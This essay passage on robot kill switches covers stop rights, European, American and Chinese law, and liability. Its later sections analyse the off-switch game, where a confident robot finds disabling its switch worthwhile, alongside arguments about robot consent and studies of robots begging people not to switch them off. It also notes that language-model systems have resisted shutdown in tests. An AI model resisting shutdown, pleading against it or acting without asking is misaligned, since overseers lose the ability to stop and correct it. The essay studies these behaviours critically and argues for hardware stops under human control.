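But the manufacturer can't see what each arm is doing. If it disables 1,000 arms at once and each spends a fifth of its time holding a part in front of someone, about 200 will be doing so when they are disabled. Remote disabling therefore needs the approved endings described earlier, and it should never be the only way to stop a robot in an emergency.

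Manufacturers also have commercial reasons to disable a machine. In 2023, Polish security researchers reported that trains built by Newag contained software that immobilized them after other companies serviced them. Newag denied responsibility. A maker of robot arms could use a similar lock against a factory that buys cheaper spare parts or falls behind on payments. A company may also delay disabling a faulty fleet to protect its reputation, which is just as serious.

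A remote link can also fail without anyone intending it. In December 2024, the company behind Moxie, a companion robot for children, announced that it was closing and that the robots, which depended on its servers, would stop working. A care home whose robot needs the manufacturer's permission every morning faces the same risk. Outsiders can also exploit the link. In 2025, security researchers reported an undocumented remote-access service in Unitree's Go1 robot dog that could let other people take control of it.

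Under the Machinery Regulation, a remote device that communicates with a machine must not cause a hazardous situation. If the network fails, the machine must still be able to stop and must not drop what it is holding. It must also collect evidence of legitimate and illegitimate changes to its software, which could help a factory prove who disabled its robot arm. These safety requirements do not determine whether a manufacturer may disable a robot over an unpaid bill. That depends on the contract and other laws, and a care home should insist on a clause that prohibits the manufacturer from doing so.

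### The state

Public authorities have a slower kind of kill switch. Under the Machinery Regulation, an authority that has good reason to believe a machine is dangerous must investigate it. If the machine does not meet the requirements, the authority requires the company to correct the fault within a reasonable period. If the company does not, the authority must restrict or ban the machine's sale, withdraw it from the market, or recall it from users. The authority can also require action on a machine that meets every requirement but is still dangerous.

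None of this helps the second worker when an arm is approaching her hand, but it is useful against a defect that affects thousands of robots, particularly when the manufacturer has an interest in denying the defect. An authority also has less to gain than the manufacturer or the employer from keeping a dangerous machine in use.

Giving the state direct access to the robots would be a mistake. A distant official knows less about the fitter's bench than the manufacturer does, and a government could use the access to shut down a company it disliked or a hospital in a country it was fighting. A central switch would also attract hackers. It is safer for an authority to issue an order that a court can review, and for people who can see the robots to carry it out.

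The candidates' strengths and weaknesses differ enough that no single one would be a good choice for every power.

| Who | Speed | Knowledge of the situation | Conflict of interest | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone within reach | About a second | Sees the danger, but may not understand the robot | Usually small | Needless stops and pranks |
| Trained operator | Fast when present | Best overall | Pressure to meet targets | Inattention or absence |
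| Supervisor or employer | Often slower | Knows the work, may not see the hand | Gains from production | Discouraging others from stopping |
| Patient or resident | Fast if the button is within reach | Knows what she wants and feels | Small, except when others need the robot | Being unable to press it |
| Manufacturer, remotely | Seconds to days | Knows about faults across the fleet | Reputation, repairs and payments | One mistake or hack affects every robot |
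| State | Days to months | Knows about reported accidents | Political | Abuse of a central power |

### The law in Europe, America and China

In a 2017 resolution on civil law rules for robotics, the European Parliament asked designers to build in obvious opt-out mechanisms, which it called kill switches, as far as reasonable design objectives allowed. The resolution wasn't binding, and the request did not specify who should be able to use the switch. The Machinery Directive of 2006 already required emergency stops on most machinery, so the request added little for factory robot arms.

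The Machinery Regulation replaces that directive on 20 January 2027. It keeps the requirement for at least one emergency stop, except on hand-held or hand-guided machines and where a stop would not reduce the risk. It also requires a stop control at every workstation. The regulation deals explicitly with machines that learn or act with some autonomy, which the directive does not. Such a machine must not act beyond its defined task and the space in which it may move, and people must be able to correct it at all times to keep it safe. Dealers may keep selling machines that manufacturers lawfully put on the market before 20 January 2027, so older arms will remain in use for years.

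*Article 14* of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems. The people an organization assigns to oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, disregard or reverse that output, and bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure.

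The two laws therefore provide for different people to stop the robot. Machinery law provides a button for somebody who has only a second to act and may know nothing about the robot. The AI Act provides for trained overseers, who might notice that a care robot has begun to skip one resident's room and stop it before anyone is in danger. A care home needs both, because the overseer may be asleep when the robot blocks a doorway, and the resident in the doorway can't know what the robot has been doing on other floors.

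In 2026, the European Union changed how the AI Act applies to machines. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the amending law appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) reports that it entered into force three days later. The law postponed the main duties for high-risk AI to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

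For machinery, however, the change is more than a delay. The text from the Council of the European Union (2026) moves the Machinery Regulation to a part of the AI Act's annex where only a few of the Act's provisions apply, and Article 14 isn't one of them. The Commission must instead add corresponding requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The aim is to spare manufacturers two overlapping sets of rules. EUROGIP points out that the effect will depend on the requirements the Commission writes.

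The Machinery Regulation requires a physical emergency stop whether or not a robot uses AI, but the wider forms of oversight have to wait. An arm with a simple distance sensor may never come under the AI rules, whereas one that uses machine learning to detect people may.

The requirements that the Commission must carry over cover the system's design and several of the manufacturer's duties. They omit the AI Act's duty on organizations that use high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The new machinery rules would therefore not require a care home to have someone on the night shift who is trained to use a robot's stop function, however good that function is. General workplace-safety law still requires employers to train staff, but it is much less specific.

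The United States has no general federal law, equivalent to the Machinery Regulation, that every industrial robot must satisfy before sale. Its workplace safety agency, OSHA, relies on employers' general duty to keep workplaces safe and on rules for machinery and hazardous energy. The detailed requirements for robots are in voluntary industry standards. More of the responsibility therefore falls on the employer, which has the clearest interest in keeping the robot running.

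China's standard for emergency stops largely follows the international one. In 2021, a government expert committee went further and published ethical norms under which people have the right to suspend an AI system at any time. This right is broader than the one in the European rules, which is limited to assigned overseers. But the norms are not legally binding, and a right to stop a robot doesn't help someone who can't reach the button.

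### Should whoever controls the switch also be liable?

It seems fair for the same party to have both control and liability. If the employer decides how fast the arm moves and also pays for any injuries, it has a financial reason to choose a safe speed, and it would have little such reason if someone else always paid. A manufacturer that could disable every robot without being liable for doing so might use that power carelessly.

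The argument fails if "control" includes the ability to press a button. The second worker can stop the arm faster than anyone else, so the principle would make her liable for accidents she failed to prevent, even though she did not design the arm, choose its speed or decide where the button should go.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this arrangement a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. Similarly, the person nearest a highly automated system may take the blame for a failure they could hardly control, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Elish developed the idea from the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. In both cases, attention fell more on the operators' and pilots' mistakes than on the systems they were trying to understand.

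The death of Elaine Herzberg, who was hit by Uber's self-driving test car in Tempe, is a less one-sided example. The test driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road and brake if needed, but investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Uber faced no criminal charges, although it had turned off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving. Vasquez had a real chance to prevent the death and deserved some of the blame, but Uber had also left the car with only safeguards that depended on her attention.

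If the arm starts half a metre from the second worker's hand and moves at 1.0 m/s, it reaches her hand in half a second, before she can press the emergency stop. An unused stop within her reach would therefore not show that she could have prevented the accident.

Failing to press the button should count against someone only if they had enough time and information to recognize the danger, the authority to stop the robot without fear of punishment, and a job that left them free to watch it. A trained overseer who watches films on duty meets these conditions, but a fitter with both hands on the part or a nurse with 30 residents usually does not.

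The European Union's new Product Liability Directive more sensibly ties liability to control over a product's software. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. Under the older rules, a manufacturer could often defend itself by showing that the defect did not exist when the product entered circulation. The new directive limits that defence where the defect comes from software or updates within the manufacturer's control, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. A company that can change the arm's software every week therefore can't claim that its responsibility ended on delivery.

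A manufacturer that can supply a necessary safety update but doesn't may be liable for the omission. This answers the objection that manufacturers held liable for robots they can reach remotely might cut the link to escape liability.

The directive still leaves room for a moral crumple zone. If someone else, such as the supervisor, contributed to the accident by making a mistake, the manufacturer remains fully liable to the injured person for damage that its defective product helped to cause. But a court may reduce the compensation if the injured person was also at fault. A manufacturer could argue that the second worker should have pressed the button, and her compensation would then depend on whether the court understood how little time half a second gave her to react. A record of the arm's position and speed would help her if her lawyers could get it.

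The directive covers defective products, but many bad decisions at work don't involve a defect. If a robot arm with no defect injures somebody because the employer put the stop button behind a cupboard, the claim is against the employer or its accident insurance. Manufacturers and employers should therefore each be liable for the decisions they had time to make. The manufacturer should be liable for the design and updates, and the employer for the settings, staffing and position of the button.

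Somebody who stops a robot in good faith should owe nothing for the lost production, even if there was no danger. Without liability, people might press the button too readily, but a needless stop in the example costs ten euros, and the employer can still discipline a worker who demonstrably does it for fun. Reluctance to stop the robot is much harder to correct, because a worker who is afraid of being charged leaves no record of the times she hesitated.

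### Separate rights to stop, restart and disable

The technical rules already separate stopping from restarting, since releasing an emergency stop must not set the machine moving. The law should also separate the right to stop a robot from the right to restart it. Anyone the robot might injure should be able to stop it. Restarting it requires knowing why it stopped, so in a workplace a trained person should first check the robot and make sure that everyone is clear of it.

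If the second worker presses the button because the arm is moving too fast, the supervisor could release it and restart the arm ten seconds later. The worker therefore needs some say over the restart while she is within the arm's reach. American rules for maintenance work offer a model. A worker who has to reach into a machine cuts off its energy and fits a personal lock, which normally nobody else may remove. The Machinery Regulation similarly requires the switches that isolate a machine from its energy supply to be lockable if reconnecting it could endanger people.

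A personal lock would be too slow for every brief stop at an assembly bench. A simpler version would allow a restart only after the person who stopped the arm confirms that she is clear, or the trained person sees for himself that she has left its reach. She could delay the restart by staying within reach, but she couldn't keep the arm off after going home.

If the arm traps someone's hand, freeing it means moving the arm again, and the trained person may be in another building. Everyone who works near the arm should therefore be allowed to use the manual release, just as they are allowed to stop the arm, and should have practised using it. Lifting the arm with its motors would still count as a restart.

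In a private home, it would make little sense to strictly separate who may stop a robot from who may restart it. Someone who lives alone and stops her robot because it startled her should be able to restart it herself, without waiting two days for a technician, since she is the one it might hurt. This applies only to ordinary stops. If the robot has detected a fault or injured her, it should stay off until someone competent has examined it.

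The decision to retire a robot permanently is seldom urgent and may be hard to reverse. The owner may normally retire a machine whenever it likes, though a care home should first make sure that residents who depend on the robot have other help. A manufacturer that discovers a serious danger should be able to suspend its robots safely for a short time, but should then have to justify this to the owner and an authority. It shouldn't be able to make a robot it has sold useless merely because the customer has it repaired elsewhere.

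Workers and residents should not have to wait for the owner or the manufacturer to act. Suppose the arm injures someone on Friday, the company replaces a sensor and wants to resume on Monday, and the second worker doesn't believe the sensor was the cause. She could use her right to stop the arm to interrupt it every few minutes, but that would amount to disabling it without any investigation. It would be better if she or the workers' representatives could require an independent inspection, with the arm locked off until the inspector has finished. The company might lose a few days' production, and the inspector might find that the sensor was to blame after all.

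## May a robot object to being switched off?

A right to stop a robot is useful only if the robot then stops. A hard-wired emergency stop ensures this regardless of the robot's software. But a voice command, an ordinary shutdown at the end of a shift and a manufacturer's remote signal all go through that software, and a walking robot needs its software to make it kneel before the power goes off. A robot that is allowed to refuse to lift an overloaded crate could check an order to stop in the same way. A robot on wheels could also drive away from a person reaching for its stop button.

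A robot with a fixed goal has a reason to resist being switched off, even if it fears nothing, because it can usually achieve that goal only while it is running. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell has remarked, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. Engineers who don't want to rely entirely on hardware to stop the robot therefore have to give it a goal that it serves better by letting people stop it.

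### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduced the problem to a single decision. A robot is considering an action that may be good or bad for a person. Its only aim is to benefit that person, but it isn't sure what she wants. It has three options:

1. Act at once, bypassing the person, for example by disabling its off switch.
2. Switch itself off, which is worth 0.
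3. Announce the action and wait. The person then either permits the action or switches the robot off.

The person knows whether the action would benefit her and permits it only if it would.

Suppose the arm is considering turning the part before the fitter has asked. With probability 0.6 this saves the fitter some trouble and is worth +10. With probability 0.4 it spoils the work and is worth −20. The three options then have these expected values:

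- Acting: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- Switching off: 0
- Waiting: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Waiting is best because the fitter prevents the bad outcome and lets the good one happen. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the person never makes a mistake, waiting is never worse than the other options, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out well or badly. The robot has no reason to resist such a person, because being switched off shows that the action was a bad idea. A power cut caused by lightning would not show this, since lightning interrupts good and bad actions alike.

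People do make mistakes, however. Suppose the fitter wrongly stops a good action with probability *e*, and wrongly permits a bad one with the same probability. Waiting is then worth

0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 + 0.4 × *e* × (−20) = 6 − 14*e*

This is still better than switching off as long as *e* is below about 0.43, so the arm should defer even to a rather careless fitter.

The result changes if the good outcome has a higher probability, such as 0.9. Acting is then worth 7 and waiting 9 − 11*e*, so waiting is better only if *e* is below about 0.18. If the fitter is wrong one time in five, waiting is worth 6.8, and disabling the switch would have the higher expected value.

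| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting if the person never errs | Waiting is best if *e* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 | 0.43 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 0.18 |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | Any error makes waiting worse |

Every row has the same possible outcomes and differs only in the robot's confidence. Waiting is useful because the person may prevent a bad action. A confident robot expects hardly any of its actions to be bad, but it still expects to lose a good action each time the person stops it by mistake.

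Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also give a formula for a robot whose beliefs about the action's value form a bell curve. The advantage of waiting over the better of the other two options is

*advantage* = *σ*² × *s* − |*μ*| × *c*

Here *μ* is the value the robot expects the action to have, and *σ*² measures its uncertainty. The slope *s* is how sharply the person's chance of permitting the action rises with its value, and *c* is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the gain from her judgement, which falls to zero as the robot becomes certain. The second is what the robot would lose if she pressed the switch at random.

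Sometimes a machine is right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and think it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. But a robot can be confident and wrong. The second worker needs the switch most when the arm has confidently mistaken her hand for a loose glove. The arm may then be 99% sure that moving is harmless, and by the arithmetic above it would defer only to somebody who errs less than 2% of the time.

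Designers can't solve this by making the robot doubt everything, because an arm that waited for the fitter's approval before each movement would be safe but useless. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the right amount of uncertainty as a fine balance.

### Where the game can go wrong

The game has only one person, who both holds the switch and receives the benefit. At the workbench, the second worker may press the button while the arm is trying to carry out the supervisor's wishes. If only his wishes count, the arm learns nothing about them from her press and has no reason to accept being switched off. The robot's goal therefore has to account for everyone it could hurt. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave games with a second person to future work.

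Even a robot that defers to people in principle may have reason not to consult them if it can misunderstand their answers. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) describes a software assistant that is 90% certain its user would like an expensive hotel. It expects a value of 40 from booking at once and 40.5 from asking first. If it confuses "yes" and "no" just 2% of the time, the value of asking falls to about 39.7, and the assistant does better by booking without asking. Speech recognition in a noisy care home could easily have a higher error rate.

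Neth adds that the robot may not value information. The proof assumes that the robot maximizes expected value and is certain to update its beliefs correctly. A robot that gives extra weight to the worst outcome may prefer not to ask, because the answer could mislead it. Perfect updating is also computationally intractable, so a realistic robot can't be sure it would use the answer properly. Neth assumes for the sake of argument that such decision rules describe AI systems, but points out that nothing in the design of today's language models obviously corresponds to them.

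*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that a robot can have a reason to disable its switch even if the person is perfectly rational, because each may have information the other lacks. Suppose the arm is lifting the part off the fitter's pinned hand, and somebody on the far side sees only an arm moving close to a colleague. Her evidence would justify stopping the arm, even though the arm's own evidence might justify continuing. The paper also shows that simple remedies, such as giving people more information, can backfire.

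### When the robot misunderstands people

A robot's estimate of how often people make mistakes depends on what it thinks they want. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that follows every order with one that infers a person's preferences from her orders and then does what it thinks she would like best.

If the person sometimes gives the wrong order, the second robot can do better for her on average, but only by sometimes disobeying. It obeys less and less as it learns, until it follows only the orders that are best for her. So far, this supports letting robots refuse, because an obedient robot can never do better than the person commanding it.

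Whether a robot does better by sometimes disobeying depends on how accurately it models the person. In simulations, Milli and colleagues gave some robots a model that left out features the person cared about, and others a model that added irrelevant ones. Robots whose models lacked features obeyed less than they should have, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models had extra features obeyed more than they would have with a correct model, but still did better than the robot that always obeyed.

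Suppose the arm models the second worker's preferences about speed and contact force but not her fright. She stops the arm whenever it swings towards her face, although it has always halted in time. No preference about speed or force explains this, so the arm treats her stops as mistakes. In the off-switch game, that raises its estimate of *e* until waiting for her no longer seems worthwhile. The arm would then ignore her because its model leaves out fright. A richer model would allow more explanations for her behaviour, so the arm would be less likely to treat her stops as mistakes.

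Milli and colleagues also propose a way to detect such gaps. The robot first obeys several orders, ten in their simulation, and checks how often its model can explain an order individually. If it often can't, the model is probably missing something, and the robot keeps obeying. They conclude that robots should eventually decide intelligently when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience for now.

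That advice comes from simulations with randomly generated preferences, not from real robots and workers. If the arm followed it for every order, it would also skip the slow-down for the supervisor. The advice is much safer for orders to stop, because obeying a mistaken one usually loses only a little work, worth about ten euros in the earlier example. A robot can therefore obey an order to stop from anybody and still check an order to go faster.

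### Would a truly autonomous machine consent?

A more ambitious argument comes from Kantian ethics. Hooker and Kim (2019), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, think that people fear autonomous machines because they confuse autonomy with independence from control. Their core argument has four steps:

1. An action is autonomous if the agent's reasons for it can explain it.
2. Reasons can explain an action only if they are coherent.
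3. Ethical principles are simply conditions that reasons must meet in order to be coherent.
4. Autonomous actions therefore cannot be unethical.

The argument depends mainly on the third step, which uses Kant's test of whether everybody could follow the same rule. Somebody who lies merely for convenience must accept that everybody may do so. But then nobody would believe the lies, and lying would no longer serve its purpose. Hooker and Kim call the liar's reasoning self-contradictory. They derive a duty to respect other agents' autonomy in a similar way, and hold that these principles bind machines as much as people.

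An earlier version that Hooker wrote alone, *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (Hooker, 2018), connects ethics to the off switch. A robot that needs repair can't carry out its duties properly, so it may be obliged to undergo it. A fully autonomous robot would therefore consent to being powered down for the repair, much as people consent to surgery.

Coherence may be too weak a test for the third step. Suppose an arm speeds up "to save time whenever an injury is very unlikely". If every robot arm did the same, they would all still save time, so the policy doesn't defeat itself. And if the risk is 1 in 100,000, no one has to believe that this particular movement will interfere with the second worker's plans. The arm could apparently be coherent and still expose her to a risk she never accepted. Hooker also derives a duty to promote other people's welfare, which might fill the gap, but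 then the arm would have to weigh consequences again.

Even if all four steps are sound, the second worker can't learn much from them about the machine next to her. A robot that behaved unethically would, by definition, not be truly autonomous. The argument can therefore never be wrong about autonomous robots, but nobody can use it to predict whether the arm on the bench is one. People need an off switch for robots that aren't autonomous. Hooker recognizes this and wants safeguards against malfunction, since some machines, like some children, will turn out to be "clever scoundrels".

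A robot also has to recognize that it needs repair. If its sensor is faulty, it may accept a technician's report. But if the fault is in the part of the program that assesses such reports, the robot may conclude that the technician is wrong and that it works perfectly. A person can refuse surgery for a similar reason, but if she were a danger to everyone near her, nobody would make the surgery depend on her consent.

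The argument covers only some cases of switching a robot off. Hooker allows people to prevent a robot's unethical behaviour by force, provided they prevent nothing else, and to switch it off for a repair it agrees to. But he thinks it would be wrong to lock a well-behaved household robot in the closet against its will during a holiday, or to throw it away because its owner wants a new one. By that standard, the second worker might wrong a truly autonomous arm if she stopped it as a precaution and it turned out to have done nothing wrong, even though emergency stops exist so that people can act before they are sure.

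Under Hooker and Kim's principle of informed consent, a robot could be switched off without violating its plans. A patient who signs a release before surgery accepts possible complications, so a complication doesn't violate the patient's plans. Likewise, a robot arm could accept from the start that it will turn the part unless somebody presses the button. Pressing the button would then be part of its plan, not interference with it. This is a good way to program a robot, but the engineers would have written the consent into the program, so it gives people no more protection than the program does.

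None of this gives today's co-robots a claim to stay switched on. Hooker regards a robot as an agent only if people can reasonably explain its behaviour by the reasons it gives, and a language model's stated reasons may not be the ones behind its actions. An emergency stop is also much less drastic than throwing a robot away, because a robot arm works as before once somebody resets it. If robots with interests ever exist, people should decide what they owe such robots well before anybody has to switch one off.

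### People asked to switch off a robot

A robot can keep itself running without touching its off switch by making people reluctant to use the switch. In *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!* (Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues, 2007), participants spent eight minutes solving a code-breaking game with the iCat, a 38 cm robot with a movable face. Its suggestions were either clever or poor, and its manner either agreeable or disagreeable. The researchers had told participants that switching the robot off would permanently erase its memory and personality.

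An experimenter then told the participants by walkie-talkie to switch the robot off, and the robot begged to stay on. Its speech slowed as they turned the dial, like that of the computer HAL in the film *2001*. All 38 in the analysis switched it off, but some took much longer than others.

| Average time until the robot was off | Disagreeable robot | Agreeable robot |
|---|---|---|
| Poor suggestions | 11.8 s | 17.7 s |
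| Clever suggestions | 15.3 s | 34.5 s |

Each group had only 8 or 11 people, and Bartneck and colleagues warn that the results should be treated with great care. Since the robot begged in every group, the experiment can't show whether begging made any difference. It does suggest that people hesitate longer before switching off a helpful and friendly robot, the kind that a manufacturer of co-robots would like to sell.

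In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?*, Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) tested the objection itself. They had 85 people, nearly all of them students, plan a week and play a question game with a Nao robot that an experimenter secretly controlled. The robot chatted and joked with some participants and kept strictly to the task with others. A voice from a loudspeaker then told them they could switch the robot off if they liked. In half the sessions, the robot begged them not to and said it was scared it would stay dark.

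| | Robot objected | Robot stayed silent |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 43 | 42 |
| Left the robot on | 13 | 1 |
| Average hesitation of those who switched it off | 10.0 s | 4.7 s |

Of the 14 people who left the robot on, eight said they had felt sorry for it, and six said they hadn't wanted to act against its will. Whether the robot had chatted with participants earlier made no significant difference to whether they switched it off. When it objected, those who did switch it off took an average of 14.4 seconds with the businesslike robot and 6.2 with the chatty one, which Horstmann and colleagues had not expected. They suspect that the businesslike robot's sudden outburst confused people. A plea from an ordinary factory arm might likewise be more distracting than one from a talkative companion, although the times varied so widely that a few very slow participants may account for much of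 the gap.

Every participant switched off the iCat, but almost a third of those whose Nao objected left it on, probably because the instructions differed. Bartneck's participants had orders to switch the robot off, while Horstmann's had a choice, and three of those who left the Nao on gave having a choice as a reason.

Neither study put anybody in danger, and the second worker would surely not hesitate for ten seconds while an arm swung towards her. But even a much shorter delay would matter. If a plea delayed her by a tenth of the 5.3 seconds that separated Horstmann's two groups, an arm moving at 1.0 m/s would travel another half a metre.

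### Warning, pleading and blocking

Whether a robot may object to being switched off depends on how it objects. It can warn people that stopping is dangerous, plead for itself, or block the switch.

| | Example | Should designers allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | An arm reports that its gripper will open when the power goes off | Yes, if the warning is true and the stop doesn't wait for it |
| Pleading | A care robot tells a resident that it is afraid of the dark | No |
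| Blocking | A robot disables its switch or drives away from someone reaching for it | No |

A warning gives people a fact they can check and use. Before an ordinary shutdown, a care robot can point out that it is still carrying a resident's tablets, so that the nurse can take them out first. If she repeats the order, the robot should switch off. An emergency stop leaves no time for this, so a robot arm that would drop its load without power should show the danger beforehand, for example with a light that stays on while it holds a load, and stay silent once somebody reaches for the button. A gripper that holds on without power would make this warning unnecessary.

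A robot that pleads not to be switched off gives people no reason they can check. Like the sobbing over the tower of cans, its pleading appeals to feelings the robot doesn't have, and lonely residents who have grown fond of the robot may be the most likely to give in. Manufacturers should leave such pleas out, even if the robot always obeys in the end.

It can be hard to tell a robot's warning from a plea to be left on. If a robot learns that people leave it on when it mentions danger, it may start to mention danger more often than the facts justify. The company could record every warning that comes before a shutdown and compare it with what then happened. If a robot arm warned of a falling part 50 times and its gripper was empty 40 of those times, the program needs to be corrected.

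A robot that blocks its off switch takes the decision away from people. Systems built on language models have sometimes resisted shutdown in tests, so engineers can't assume that a robot with such a model won't interfere with its switch. This is another reason to keep the emergency stop on separate hardware.

A walking robot that kneels before it loses power delays the stop, but it isn't blocking the stop if people approved the delay in advance and the robot can't extend it. A timer outside the robot's program can enforce the limit.

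This rule is hardest to defend when the robot should keep moving. If a colleague misunderstands a rescue and presses the button, the arm has to stop, and the fitter's hand stays trapped until somebody uses the manual release. The alternative is worse, because an arm that could ignore the button during a rescue could also ignore it whenever it wrongly classified something else as a rescue.

Designers can keep the toddler from halting the car on a motorway without making an exception that requires the car to judge the child. They can put the switch out of the child's reach and make a stop request bring the car to the roadside. A resident with dementia who keeps stopping a care robot needs a similar solution, such as a nurse changing the robot's route, rather than a robot that learns to disregard the resident.
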